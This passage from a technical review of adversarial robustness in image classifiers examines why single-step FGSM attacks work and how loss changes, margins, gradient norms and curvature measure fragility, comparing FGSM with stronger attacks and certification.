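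*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* corrects the 2014 argument in a different way. To stop signals from growing through the layers, standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, n. A typical weight therefore shrinks as 1/√n, and the sum of n absolute weights grows as √n instead of n. The paper proves that this √n growth holds for most standard feedforward networks before training, almost regardless of their architecture.

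The prediction also held for trained networks. The experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, with a similar convolutional network trained at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the average $\|g\|_1$ grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Strong adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually removed it.

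The two enlargement experiments seem to conflict, since both added pixels without adding information. Training probably explains the difference. SVM training penalises large weights, so when 51 pixels replace one, it can spread the old weight over them and leave the sum of absolute weights unchanged. A network starts with random weights on all the new pixels, and ordinary training does little to average them out. If so, vulnerability grows with image size because of how networks are initialised and trained, not because of high dimension alone.

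### Linear classifiers that resist small changes

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, even though its input has 10,000 dimensions. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, so the label changes only when the image is halfway to the other class. An FGSM attack would need ε of about 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, or 128 brightness levels.

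On their account, a classifier's vulnerability depends on the angle of its boundary. The safest boundary lies halfway between the average images of the two classes, at right angles to the line joining them. But the images may hardly vary in some other direction, such as a fine pattern of pixels that photographs rarely contain. Tilting the boundary towards that direction then barely affects the classification of real images, but it brings the boundary very close to all of them. In one calculation, where the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the main one, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the images.

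Tanay and Griffin produced such a tilt by replacing 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with random noise. An SVM that tolerated some training errors deviated from the safest boundary by about 3 degrees, while one that had to fit every training image deviated by about 87 degrees. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled the second SVM. On the MNIST digits, the deviation rose from about 4 to 83 degrees as they weakened the penalty on large weights. They suggested that deep networks overfit in a similar way, though they tested only linear classifiers.

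Tanay and Griffin also disputed the 2014 paper's interpretation of its logistic regression example. They argued that the weights do resemble the digits, since they look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, and that the perturbations are large and plainly visible. If so, the example does little to explain why invisible changes fool a classifier of photographs.

Boundary tilting is an objection to treating linearity as the reason the boundary is so close to the inputs. It doesn't weaken the case for a single step, because one gradient gives the direction of the shortest path across a flat boundary, however tilted the boundary is.

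### How much linearity one step needs

The strictest version of the third premise is that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on the same linear piece of the network. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds the exact points on the straight line between two images where a unit switches, without sampling.

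The lines from original images to FGSM images crossed many pieces, and tended to cross more per unit of distance than lines in random directions. In one set of results for ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, although for a quarter of the lines it was 0.99 or less. This test is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250%, and they concluded that the linear approximation is poor.

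Networks trained for robustness crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones. This fits poorly with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since the more linear networks were more robust. A linear function is vulnerable only if it is also steep. In the experiments of *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, the average size of the input gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the training method.

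FGSM can succeed with much less than a constant gradient. Write s for the sign pattern, sign(g). Leaving clipping aside, the exact change in loss is the sum of the slopes met along the way:

$$J(x+\varepsilon s)-J(x)=\int_0^\varepsilon s\cdot\nabla_x J(x+ts)\,dt=\bar a\,\varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average slope along the step divided by the slope at the start. If the loss is linear, $\bar a$ is 1 and FGSM achieves its full predicted gain. The loss rises whenever $\bar a$ is above zero, and the label changes if the rise is large enough. The predicted gain is so much larger than the effect of noise that a small $\bar a$ can suffice. With Gaussian-like slopes and $\bar a$ = 0.1, FGSM still raises the loss by about twice the first-order effect of typical noise on an MNIST digit, and by about 31 times that effect on a 224 × 224 photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues had already written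 that the perturbation only needs a positive dot product with the gradient and a large enough ε.

A gradient difference of 250% does not determine $\bar a$. If the added part of the gradient is at right angles to s, $\bar a$ stays at 1. If it points along the original gradient, the attack does better than predicted, and if it points the other way, the attack can fail. The loss gradient can also change a lot when the score is linear. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, where the size of the loss gradient is proportional to 1 − p, and p is the probability of the correct class. Moving from p = 0.99 to the boundary at p = 0.5 still makes that gradient fifty times larger, a difference of 4,900%.

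In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved a general bound for steps that follow the gradient itself, the L2 version of the attack. The relative error in the predicted change of the output is at most the largest relative change in the gradient within reach of the step. If the gradient changes by less than 100%, the output must move in the intended direction, but the bound gives no such guarantee when the gradient changes by 250%.

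In two-layer networks with random weights, the gradient hardly changes over a wide region. With high probability, one step about 1/√n times as long as the input, where n is the input dimension, therefore flips the sign of the output. The switching of individual ReLU units matters only at much smaller distances, where it averages out. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a broader class of units. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended it to any fixed number of layers, if the layers are wide enough. They also showed that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network becomes almost constant, which rules out adversarial examples.

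Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. But the theorems cover only untrained networks, which have not learned to classify images, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

For trained networks, the answer seems to depend on the budget. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* tested CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small sign steps while staying within the budget. At a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3 brightness levels, or a sixth of the usual 8/255), first-order effects explained most of the damage. Training against one-step attacks also gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training against PGD.

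The linear prediction becomes inaccurate at larger budgets. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, the error rate under FGSM stayed at about two thirds while ε grew sixteenfold. If $\bar a$ had stayed near 1, the gain in loss would also have grown sixteenfold, and nearly every image should have been misclassified. The original gradient therefore seems to predict the loss well for the first level or two, and progressively worse after that. The weaker premise, that $\bar a$ is positive, holds for most images in ordinary networks, since FGSM could not raise the loss if $\bar a$ were negative. It can fail after adversarial training, which can produce a network that resists one step but not several.

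### Features instead of pixels

Other explanations start from what networks learn. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), attribute adversarial examples to patterns that genuinely predict the label but that a small perturbation can overturn. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, state the condition as

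$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > \mathbb{E}[y\,f(x+\Delta(x))]$$

where f is the feature, y is the label and Δ(x) is the adversarial change. Ilyas and colleagues found such features in standard datasets, and removing them from the training images made classifiers less vulnerable but also less accurate. They also altered images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new classifier on them. It learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained useful information.

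This account implies that an FGSM pattern is more than noise and should often fool other models trained on the same data. It doesn't determine how many steps an attack needs. One step is enough if the network's response to these features is roughly linear over the budget, so the account can be combined with the weaker premise.

Barati and colleagues offer a different explanation. As training data grow, a classifier may approach the right answer at each point without its worst error shrinking at the same rate, leaving regions of error between the training examples. They illustrate this with polynomials that fit the training points but oscillate between them. If networks oscillated like that, a long single step could overshoot a region of error, and iterative attacks would have a clear advantage. They acknowledge that their account does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between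 architectures.

Recent work has focused on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference stays small in ordinary images because they contain few features at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly and make their effects on one target add up. The 2014 argument is similar, except that the small effects come from pixels instead of interfering features.

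Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small linear networks that had to squeeze k classes into m dimensions. The best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k has a formula,

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ maps the input into the m dimensions and each w is the direction the network uses to score a class. This is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so one step would be optimal. Perturbations found by PGD matched the formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When m equalled k, the classes no longer interfered, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the true class. These networks were still linear, so like Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images they show that linearity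 alone is not enough.

The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared the interference between classes with the pattern of successful PGD attacks. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had only 2 dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had 10. The 2-dimensional networks were only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the 10-dimensional ones. Without this bottleneck, strong penalties on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They present their account as a refinement of the linear one, which doesn't specify which directions are sensitive.

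In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used a single-step L2 attack, with a little noise added first, on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. The attack generally did more damage to networks with more superposition, and adversarial training reduced the superposition.

Gorton and Lewis then compared FGSM with PGD on ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, using a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features were active in each layer. In the first layer, FGSM images activated about 1.3 times as many features as clean images. In the last group of layers, the averages were 126 features for clean images, 128 for FGSM and 351 for PGD. They take this as a sign that iterative attacks are better at exploiting interference that builds up through the network. A single gradient, computed at the original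 image, cannot account for features that become active only as the image changes. But the counts do not show which features were active, so FGSM may have replaced some features with others without increasing the total.

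## Change in loss after one step as a measure of fragility

Running FGSM gives two losses for each image, one before the step and one after. The average difference over a test set is a measure of fragility that takes little compute, and a larger rise seems to indicate a more fragile classifier. However, the loss depends on the classifier's confidence as well as the label it chooses, so two classifiers that assign the same label to every possible image can have very different loss changes.

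### Four quantities

Let δ be the change that FGSM makes to an image after clipping, and let g be the input gradient at the original image. The loss change then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{J(x+\delta)-J(x)}_{\text{loss change}} \;=\; \underbrace{g\cdot\delta}_{\text{first-order prediction}} \;+\; \underbrace{E}_{\text{linearity gap}}$$

Measuring the change in loss takes a forward pass on the altered image, while the first-order prediction needs only the gradient $g$. This prediction is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ if clipping changes nothing, and smaller otherwise. For a smooth network and a small step $\delta$, the measured change minus the prediction is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This difference therefore measures the curvature of the loss only along the step.

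The fourth quantity, the drop in accuracy, is the share of images classified correctly before the step minus the FGSM accuracy. It changes only when a predicted label changes.

In the four-pixel logistic example, a step of ε = 0.2 lowers the score from 1.3 to −0.3 and raises the loss by 0.613, from 0.241 to 0.854. The probability of the correct class at the original image is 0.786, so the first-order prediction of the rise is 0.2 × 8 × 0.214 = 0.343, about 0.27 less than the actual rise. Because the score is linear in the pixels, this gap comes entirely from the convexity of the cross-entropy loss, which rises faster as the score falls. A gap in the cross-entropy loss therefore does not prove that the network itself is curved.

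### The same decisions with different losses

Multiplying all the weights of the logistic model by a positive constant multiplies every score by the same constant. With the bias at zero, no score changes sign, so the model labels every image as before. The losses, however, change a great deal:

| Weights multiplied by | Loss before | Loss after | Loss change | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
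| 0.1 | 0.630 | 0.708 | 0.078 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.854 | 0.613 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.000002 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 0.00004 |
| 100 (exact arithmetic) | almost 0 | 30 | 30 | almost 0 |

The model with weights ten times larger is five times as fragile as the original when measured by the change in loss, but more than 9,000 times as robust when measured by the first-order prediction. Yet all four models misclassify the image at the same perturbation size, ε = 0.1625.

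For any number of classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

If the wrong classes have almost no probability, the gradient of the loss is almost zero, however steeply the logits change. In an example from the Captum tutorial, a small CIFAR-10 network assigned a probability of 0.9997 to the correct class for a photograph of a truck, leaving only 0.0003 for all the wrong classes combined. FGSM still cut the correct class's probability to 0.042, raising the loss by about 3.2.

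With weights 100 times larger, the attack can fail altogether. The gradient is then proportional to $e^{-130}$, or about $3\times10^{-57}$, which is below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about $10^{-45}$. The gradient therefore rounds to zero, and because sign(0) is 0, the attack leaves the image unchanged. The loss change and the drop in accuracy are both zero, although the old pattern of ±0.2 would still flip the label. Software that computes p and then subtracts it from 1 has this problem at a much lower score, about 17.

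In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed the same failure in a published CIFAR-10 classifier. They ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient, and the measured accuracy fell sharply. Multiplying the logits can also help. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that multiplying another defence's logits by 10 strengthened PGD against it.

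With three or more classes, the scale of the logits can also change the direction of the step. When the logits are large, the runner-up class accounts for almost the whole sum in the formula above, and when they are small, all the wrong classes have about equal weight. The signs of the gradient can differ between these cases, so FGSM accuracy can also depend on scale.

Comparing raw loss changes or raw gradient norms is therefore unsafe between architectures, between training methods, or before and after adding a defence to a network. Within one network, comparing different budgets or different perturbations of the same images is safe. Comparing two images is riskier, because the network may be much more confident about one of them.

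This problem affects recent claims too. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" to gradient-based untargeted attacks after training with a high temperature, a constant that divides the logits before the softmax. A network can compensate for a high temperature by learning larger logits. If the attack then uses those logits without dividing them by the temperature, its gradient may vanish as in the example, so the result needs checking with a loss that does not depend on the logits' scale. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how very high and very low temperatures can disrupt an attacker's search without changing the network's decisions.

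### Measures that do not depend on scale

The simplest repair is to replace the loss with the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit:

$$M(x) = z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

The classifier is right when the margin M is positive. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies the margin and its gradient by that constant, so the sign pattern stays the same. The drop in margin still depends on the scale, but the ratio of the drop to the original margin does not. A ratio above 1 means the label has flipped. In the four-pixel example, the drop is 1.6 and the original margin is 1.3, which gives a ratio of 1.23 for all four sets of weights.

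Very small logits can in principle still make the gradient of the margin round to zero. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves this ratio unchanged. It needs at least three classes. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist maximum-norm attacks. The best version of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin and 50.47% with DLR. Cross-entropy thus missed failures on more than 4% of the images, even with many steps. The margin and DLR were equally good on average, but on individual networks the margin was up to 21 percentage points worse and never more than 5 points better.

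Temperature normalisation keeps the cross-entropy loss. For each network, the tester finds the temperature that minimises the loss on clean held-out images and divides the logits by it. Multiplying a network's logits by ten also multiplies this temperature by ten, so the scaling cancels. This corrects a constant factor for the whole network but does not equalise confidence between images, so the gradient can still be near zero for an image the network classifies very confidently.

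### Averages and curves

A few images can dominate the average loss change, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose two binary classifiers each have a loss of 0.1 on every one of 100 images. Under attack, the first classifier's loss rises by 0.1 on 95 images and by 30 on the other five, while the second's rises by 0.7 on every image. The average rise is 1.6 for the first and 0.7 for the second. But a binary classifier is wrong on an image once its loss exceeds log 2, or about 0.693, so the first still gets 95 images right and the second gets none. Medians and other percentiles show this difference, as does the average fall in the probability of the correct class, which cannot exceed 1. For ε = 0.15 on the −1 to 1 scale, Captum's tutorial reports that this probability fell from an average of 0.46 to 0.04 over about 500 images, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 3.0%.

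The average gradient norm can hide an even sharper split between images. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, computed $\|g\|_1$ for 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the average was 3,013 overall, 3,021 for photographs on which ten-step PGD succeeded, and 0.030 for those on which it failed. PGD failed on only about 25 photographs, and AutoAttack fooled the network on all of them. Their tiny gradients had therefore hindered PGD without making the network robust, as with the overconfident logistic model.

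A single budget can also hide differences between networks, because every network ends up near zero accuracy if ε is too large. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, scored robustness with FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack pushed nearly all the networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. Another solution is to test several budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 to show how performance degrades.

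For FGSM, the tester can plot the average loss change against the budget. Near zero, the slope of this curve is the average $\|g\|_1$, apart from clipping. At larger budgets, the distance between the curve and a straight line continuing that initial slope is the average linearity gap. A curve that bends upwards may only reflect the convexity of cross-entropy. If the curve flattens or turns down while many images are still correctly classified, the original gradient no longer gives a good direction for increasing the loss.

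The test also needs a baseline to separate the effect of the step's direction from that of its size. The tester adds ε or −ε to each pixel at random and averages the change in loss over several draws. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that such noise can lower the loss. In the four-pixel example, seven of the sixteen sign patterns raise the loss, seven lower it and two leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.06, a tenth of the FGSM value. Since the first-order effects of random signs cancel on average, a large average rise under this baseline indicates curvature, or an ε so large that almost any change does damage.

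### The smallest budget that flips a label

A tester can look for the smallest ε at which each image's predicted label changes, instead of fixing ε and recording the loss. This smallest ε is in pixel units, so it is easier to compare between networks than a loss is. It also shows how close each image is to an error, whereas accuracy at a single ε only separates the images classified correctly from those misclassified. Captum includes a tool for this search, which can try values in order or repeatedly halve an interval.

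Halving is risky with FGSM because a larger step is not always more damaging. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, accuracy after the least-likely-class step was slightly higher at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, so some images must have returned to the correct class. Starting from a small ε and raising it in small increments is safer.

The smallest successful ε along the FGSM direction is an upper limit on the true minimum, since another direction may cause an error at a smaller ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting robust accuracy against ε and calls the result the robustness–perturbation curve. At each ε, the curve gives the share of images that remain correctly classified under every perturbation of that size. A curve measured with FGSM lies on or above the true one. Attacks designed to find minimum perturbations get closer to it, and some also avoid the scale problem. *Minimally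 distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the logits does not change the image its attack returns, because the attack uses the gradients of differences between logits.

A good report of an FGSM loss test would include:

- the pixel scale, the budgets and whether the attack clips the image
- the loss used to compute the gradient and the loss used to report the result, with any temperature
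- the share of images whose gradient is zero or close to it
- the median and upper percentiles of the loss change as well as the mean, and the accuracy at each budget
- the same figures for random signs

The tester should also use the same images for every network. If the tester evaluates each network only on the images it originally classified correctly, a less accurate network gets an easier set.

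### When a small slope guarantees safety

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derived a condition that links the gradient to the minimum perturbation. It uses a loss for which every value below a threshold $\ell_0$ means a correct answer, such as the negative margin with a threshold of zero. For the maximum norm, no perturbation within ε can cause an error if

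$$\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1 + \omega(\varepsilon) \;<\; \ell_0-\ell(x)$$

Here ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear prediction, over all images and all perturbations within the budget. The sum of the predicted increase in loss and ω(ε) must be smaller than the distance to the threshold.

An image with a small gradient can therefore still be fragile, because its loss may already be close to the threshold or may curve upwards away from the image. Finlay and Oberman use the first reason to explain why a high softmax temperature does not make a network robust. A high temperature shrinks the gradients, but it also pushes the outputs for all the classes towards the same value, which shrinks the distance to the threshold.

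In practice, nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples and compared the resulting upper limits on error with the errors that four attacks caused on 1,000 images. They tested five CIFAR-10 networks at two budgets each, and the error under attack exceeded the limit in three of the ten cases. In one of these, the limit was 19.4% and the attacks caused 24.9% error. For an undefended network the limit was 100%, which is uninformative. The estimate is therefore a heuristic, and the limits based on it can be too low.

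### Training for small slopes and low curvature

Researchers can also test whether these quantities matter by training networks to reduce them and then running strong attacks. An input-gradient penalty adds a multiple of the gradient's norm to the training loss. With the L1 norm, it penalises the first-order prediction of the increase in loss. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments, a penalty on the squared L1 norm cut the CIFAR-10 error under attack at 8/255 from 98.9% to 58.7%, but raised the error on clean images from 4.4% to 9.0%. Adversarial training at the same perturbation size gave errors of 46.0% under attack and 16.3% on clean images.

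Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got closer to adversarial training with a Swin transformer, a modern ImageNet architecture:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network was trained only on clean images, yet it achieved more than 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The gap between the two grows from 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points as the perturbation budget increases, as expected if the slope at the original image becomes less informative further from it.

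The gradient penalty worked much better with smooth GeLU units than with ReLUs. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty had 30.00% accuracy under AutoAttack with GeLUs, but only 6.82% with ReLUs. With adversarial training, the two versions differed by only one percentage point. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the ReLU network's failure to abrupt jumps in its gradient, which make the penalty hard to minimise. That network's accuracy on clean images was only 16.94%, so the failure was in training and does not show that a ReLU network with small slopes would be fragile.

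Curvature regularisation (CURE) penalises changes in the gradient rather than its size. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, 2018) compared the gradient at each image with the gradient a short distance along the FGSM direction, and fine-tuned the network to make the two more alike. They chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most strongly along it. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The linearity gap of an FGSM step should therefore capture much of the curvature, even though it measures only one direction.

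After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a ResNet-18 had 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, up from 0%. The larger WideResNet-28×10 reached 41.4%. With adversarial training, the same architectures reached 43.7% and 45.8%. Reducing curvature therefore accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not say whether the rest came from higher-order effects or from their choice of settings.

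Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used the largest linearity gap anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|J(x+\delta)-J(x)-g\cdot\delta\right|$$

Qin and colleagues measured γ in CIFAR-10 networks whose adversarial training used different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and accuracy under a strong attack was 0%. With four, eight or sixteen steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy under the attack was about 46%. Clean accuracy was between 83% and 88% in every case, so it did not reveal which networks were fragile. Finding γ took 50 optimisation steps, whereas FGSM takes one. The gap along the FGSM direction cannot exceed γ, so a small gap there does not rule out a high γ.

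Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises γ and, optionally, the size of the first-order prediction. A network trained with two optimisation steps on γ alone reached 44.5% under their strongest attack, whereas two-step adversarial training reached 0%. They also compared the full method with other ways of training the same CIFAR-10 architecture, including TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy. The weaker attack takes 20 sign steps, and the stronger one tries every wrong class in turn:

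| Training | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 48.79% | 7.97 |
| LLR | 54.24% | 51.13% | 3.11 |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 49.48% | 2.15 |
| CURE | 48.56% | 45.43% | 3.13 |

LLR and CURE, the two methods that directly reduce curvature, both show small differences between the attacks, but their robust accuracies are almost six points apart. Low curvature thus seems to be a better sign that a weak attack measures robustness reliably than that the classifier is robust. The advantage of LLR over adversarial training depended on the perturbation budget. On ImageNet, LLR had 47.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 and adversarial training had 39.7%, but both had about 6% at 16/255.

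### Recent tests of cheap indicators

The training experiments don't show whether these quantities can be used to rank networks that weren't trained to reduce them. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses the average gradient norm and the variance of the gradient under small random changes to the image as indicators that require no attack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They added a linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes to each of 42 pretrained image encoders, then attacked them with one step, 10 steps of PGD and 200 steps of PGD. The main experiments used an L2 budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, so the single step was the L2 version of FGSM.

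To avoid the scale problem, they measured margins instead of losses and divided everything by L, the drop in margin that the gradient predicts. For an original margin M, a one-step drop $D_1$ and a drop $D_k$ after k steps of PGD, they defined

$$\lambda=\frac{M}{L},\qquad \kappa=\frac{L-D_1}{L},\qquad \rho_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}$$

Here λ is the margin relative to the predicted drop, κ is the shortfall of the single step, and $\rho_k$, the "drift", is the extra damage from iterating. Without iteration, the four-pixel example has λ = 0.81 and κ = 0 regardless of the size of the weights.

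The single step usually did less damage than the gradient predicted. It did more in only 2,741 of 39,172 records (7%), where each record is one image on one encoder. In the logistic example, by contrast, the convexity of cross-entropy made the prediction too low. The step did not increase the margin in any record, so the gradient always pointed in a useful direction for these encoders, even where it predicted too much damage.

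The researchers then asked which quantities could identify encoders that do well against 10 steps of PGD but badly against 200. One vision transformer, for instance, fell from 60.1% to 8.4%. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1:

| Indicator | Correlation with the fall from 10 to 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Median drift, $\rho_{10}$ | +0.811 |
| Extra damage from iterating, not divided by L | +0.580 |
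| Median ratio of margin to predicted drop, λ | −0.020 |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | −0.006 |

λ, the only indicator in the table that needs no attack, was useless for this purpose. Drift worked much better, and dividing by L accounted for much of its advantage over the undivided version. The result also held for a maximum-norm budget of 0.375/255, with a correlation of +0.819. However, drift requires ten steps of PGD with several restarts, so it takes little compute only compared with the 200-step attack. Drift took 2.15 GPU-hours for all the encoders, while the attack took 41.03.

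These correlations concern the fall in accuracy between two attacks, so a low value does not mean that an indicator is unrelated to robustness in general. In four comparisons between a robust encoder and an ordinary one of the same architecture, the median λ was 4.27 to 39.18 higher in the robust encoder, and none of the robust encoders lost accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps. Similarly, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found average gradient norms 53 to 104 times smaller in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary networks of the same architecture. Measures that use a single gradient can thus separate networks trained for robustness from ordinary ones, but λ could not identify the most fragile of the ordinary networks.

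The one-step shortfall κ was more useful for individual images. Huang and colleagues took images that had survived a 200-step attack on five of the encoders and attacked them with 500 steps. None of the 478 images with both κ and drift below 0.3 failed. With κ above 0.7 and drift still below 0.3, 8 of 81 failed, and with both above 0.7, 79 of 283 failed.

They also fine-tuned two encoders with LLR and with their own method, which is meant to reduce drift without lowering λ. On Swin-B, LLR reduced the median drift by 1.02, compared with 0.54 for their method, but it also lowered λ by 0.60, while their method left λ almost unchanged. The share of images that survived 50 steps of PGD rose by 7.5 percentage points with LLR and by 25.7 with their method.

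## Accuracy under FGSM compared with accuracy under stronger attacks

FGSM accuracy is easier to interpret than the change in loss because it depends only on the predicted labels, and it can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it. If a classifier labels 60% of the test images correctly after the FGSM step, its robust accuracy at that budget is at most 60% and could be as low as zero.

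### Upper and lower limits on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so one harmful perturbation is enough to rule the image out. If FGSM changes the label, anyone can confirm the result by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier again. A failed FGSM attack shows only that one perturbation is harmless, and a CIFAR-10 image would have $2^{3072}$ possible perturbations even if each value could move only up or down by exactly ε.

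The same reasoning applies to any attack. Certification, a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes an image's label, errs in the opposite direction:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack}$$

A low FGSM accuracy is enough to show that a classifier is not robust, but a high one needs to be checked with a stronger attack. An attack that is stronger on average can still fail on some images that FGSM fools, so a tester who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Treating FGSM accuracy as an upper limit on robust accuracy also assumes that the attack stayed within the budget and that the altered image still belongs to its original class. If the tester uses a sample of 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way.

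The simplest way to certify an image is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of values that each unit could take when the pixels vary within the budget. In the four-pixel example, the original score is 1.3 and the absolute weights sum to 8. At ε = 0.1, the score must lie between 0.5 and 2.1, so it stays positive and the image is certifiably robust. At ε = 0.2, the lowest possible score is −0.3, and FGSM finds the image that produces it. The attack and the certificate agree at both budgets because the score is linear. In a deep network, the calculation assumes that all the units in a layer can reach their extremes at once, which is usually impossible. The computed ranges become wider with each layer, so certification can fail on an image that is robust.

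The two limits are close together for some networks trained specifically for certification. Croce and Hein tested one such MNIST network at ε = 0.3. Its original evaluation had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, so the original figure was at least 2.4 points too high. The certified accuracy was 93.32%. For a CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the limits at 8/255 are 32.24% and 32.64%. However, that network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network on the same leaderboard.

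### What extra steps find

The basic iterative method is the most direct extension of FGSM. It takes a small sign step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats:

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_k,y))\right\}$$

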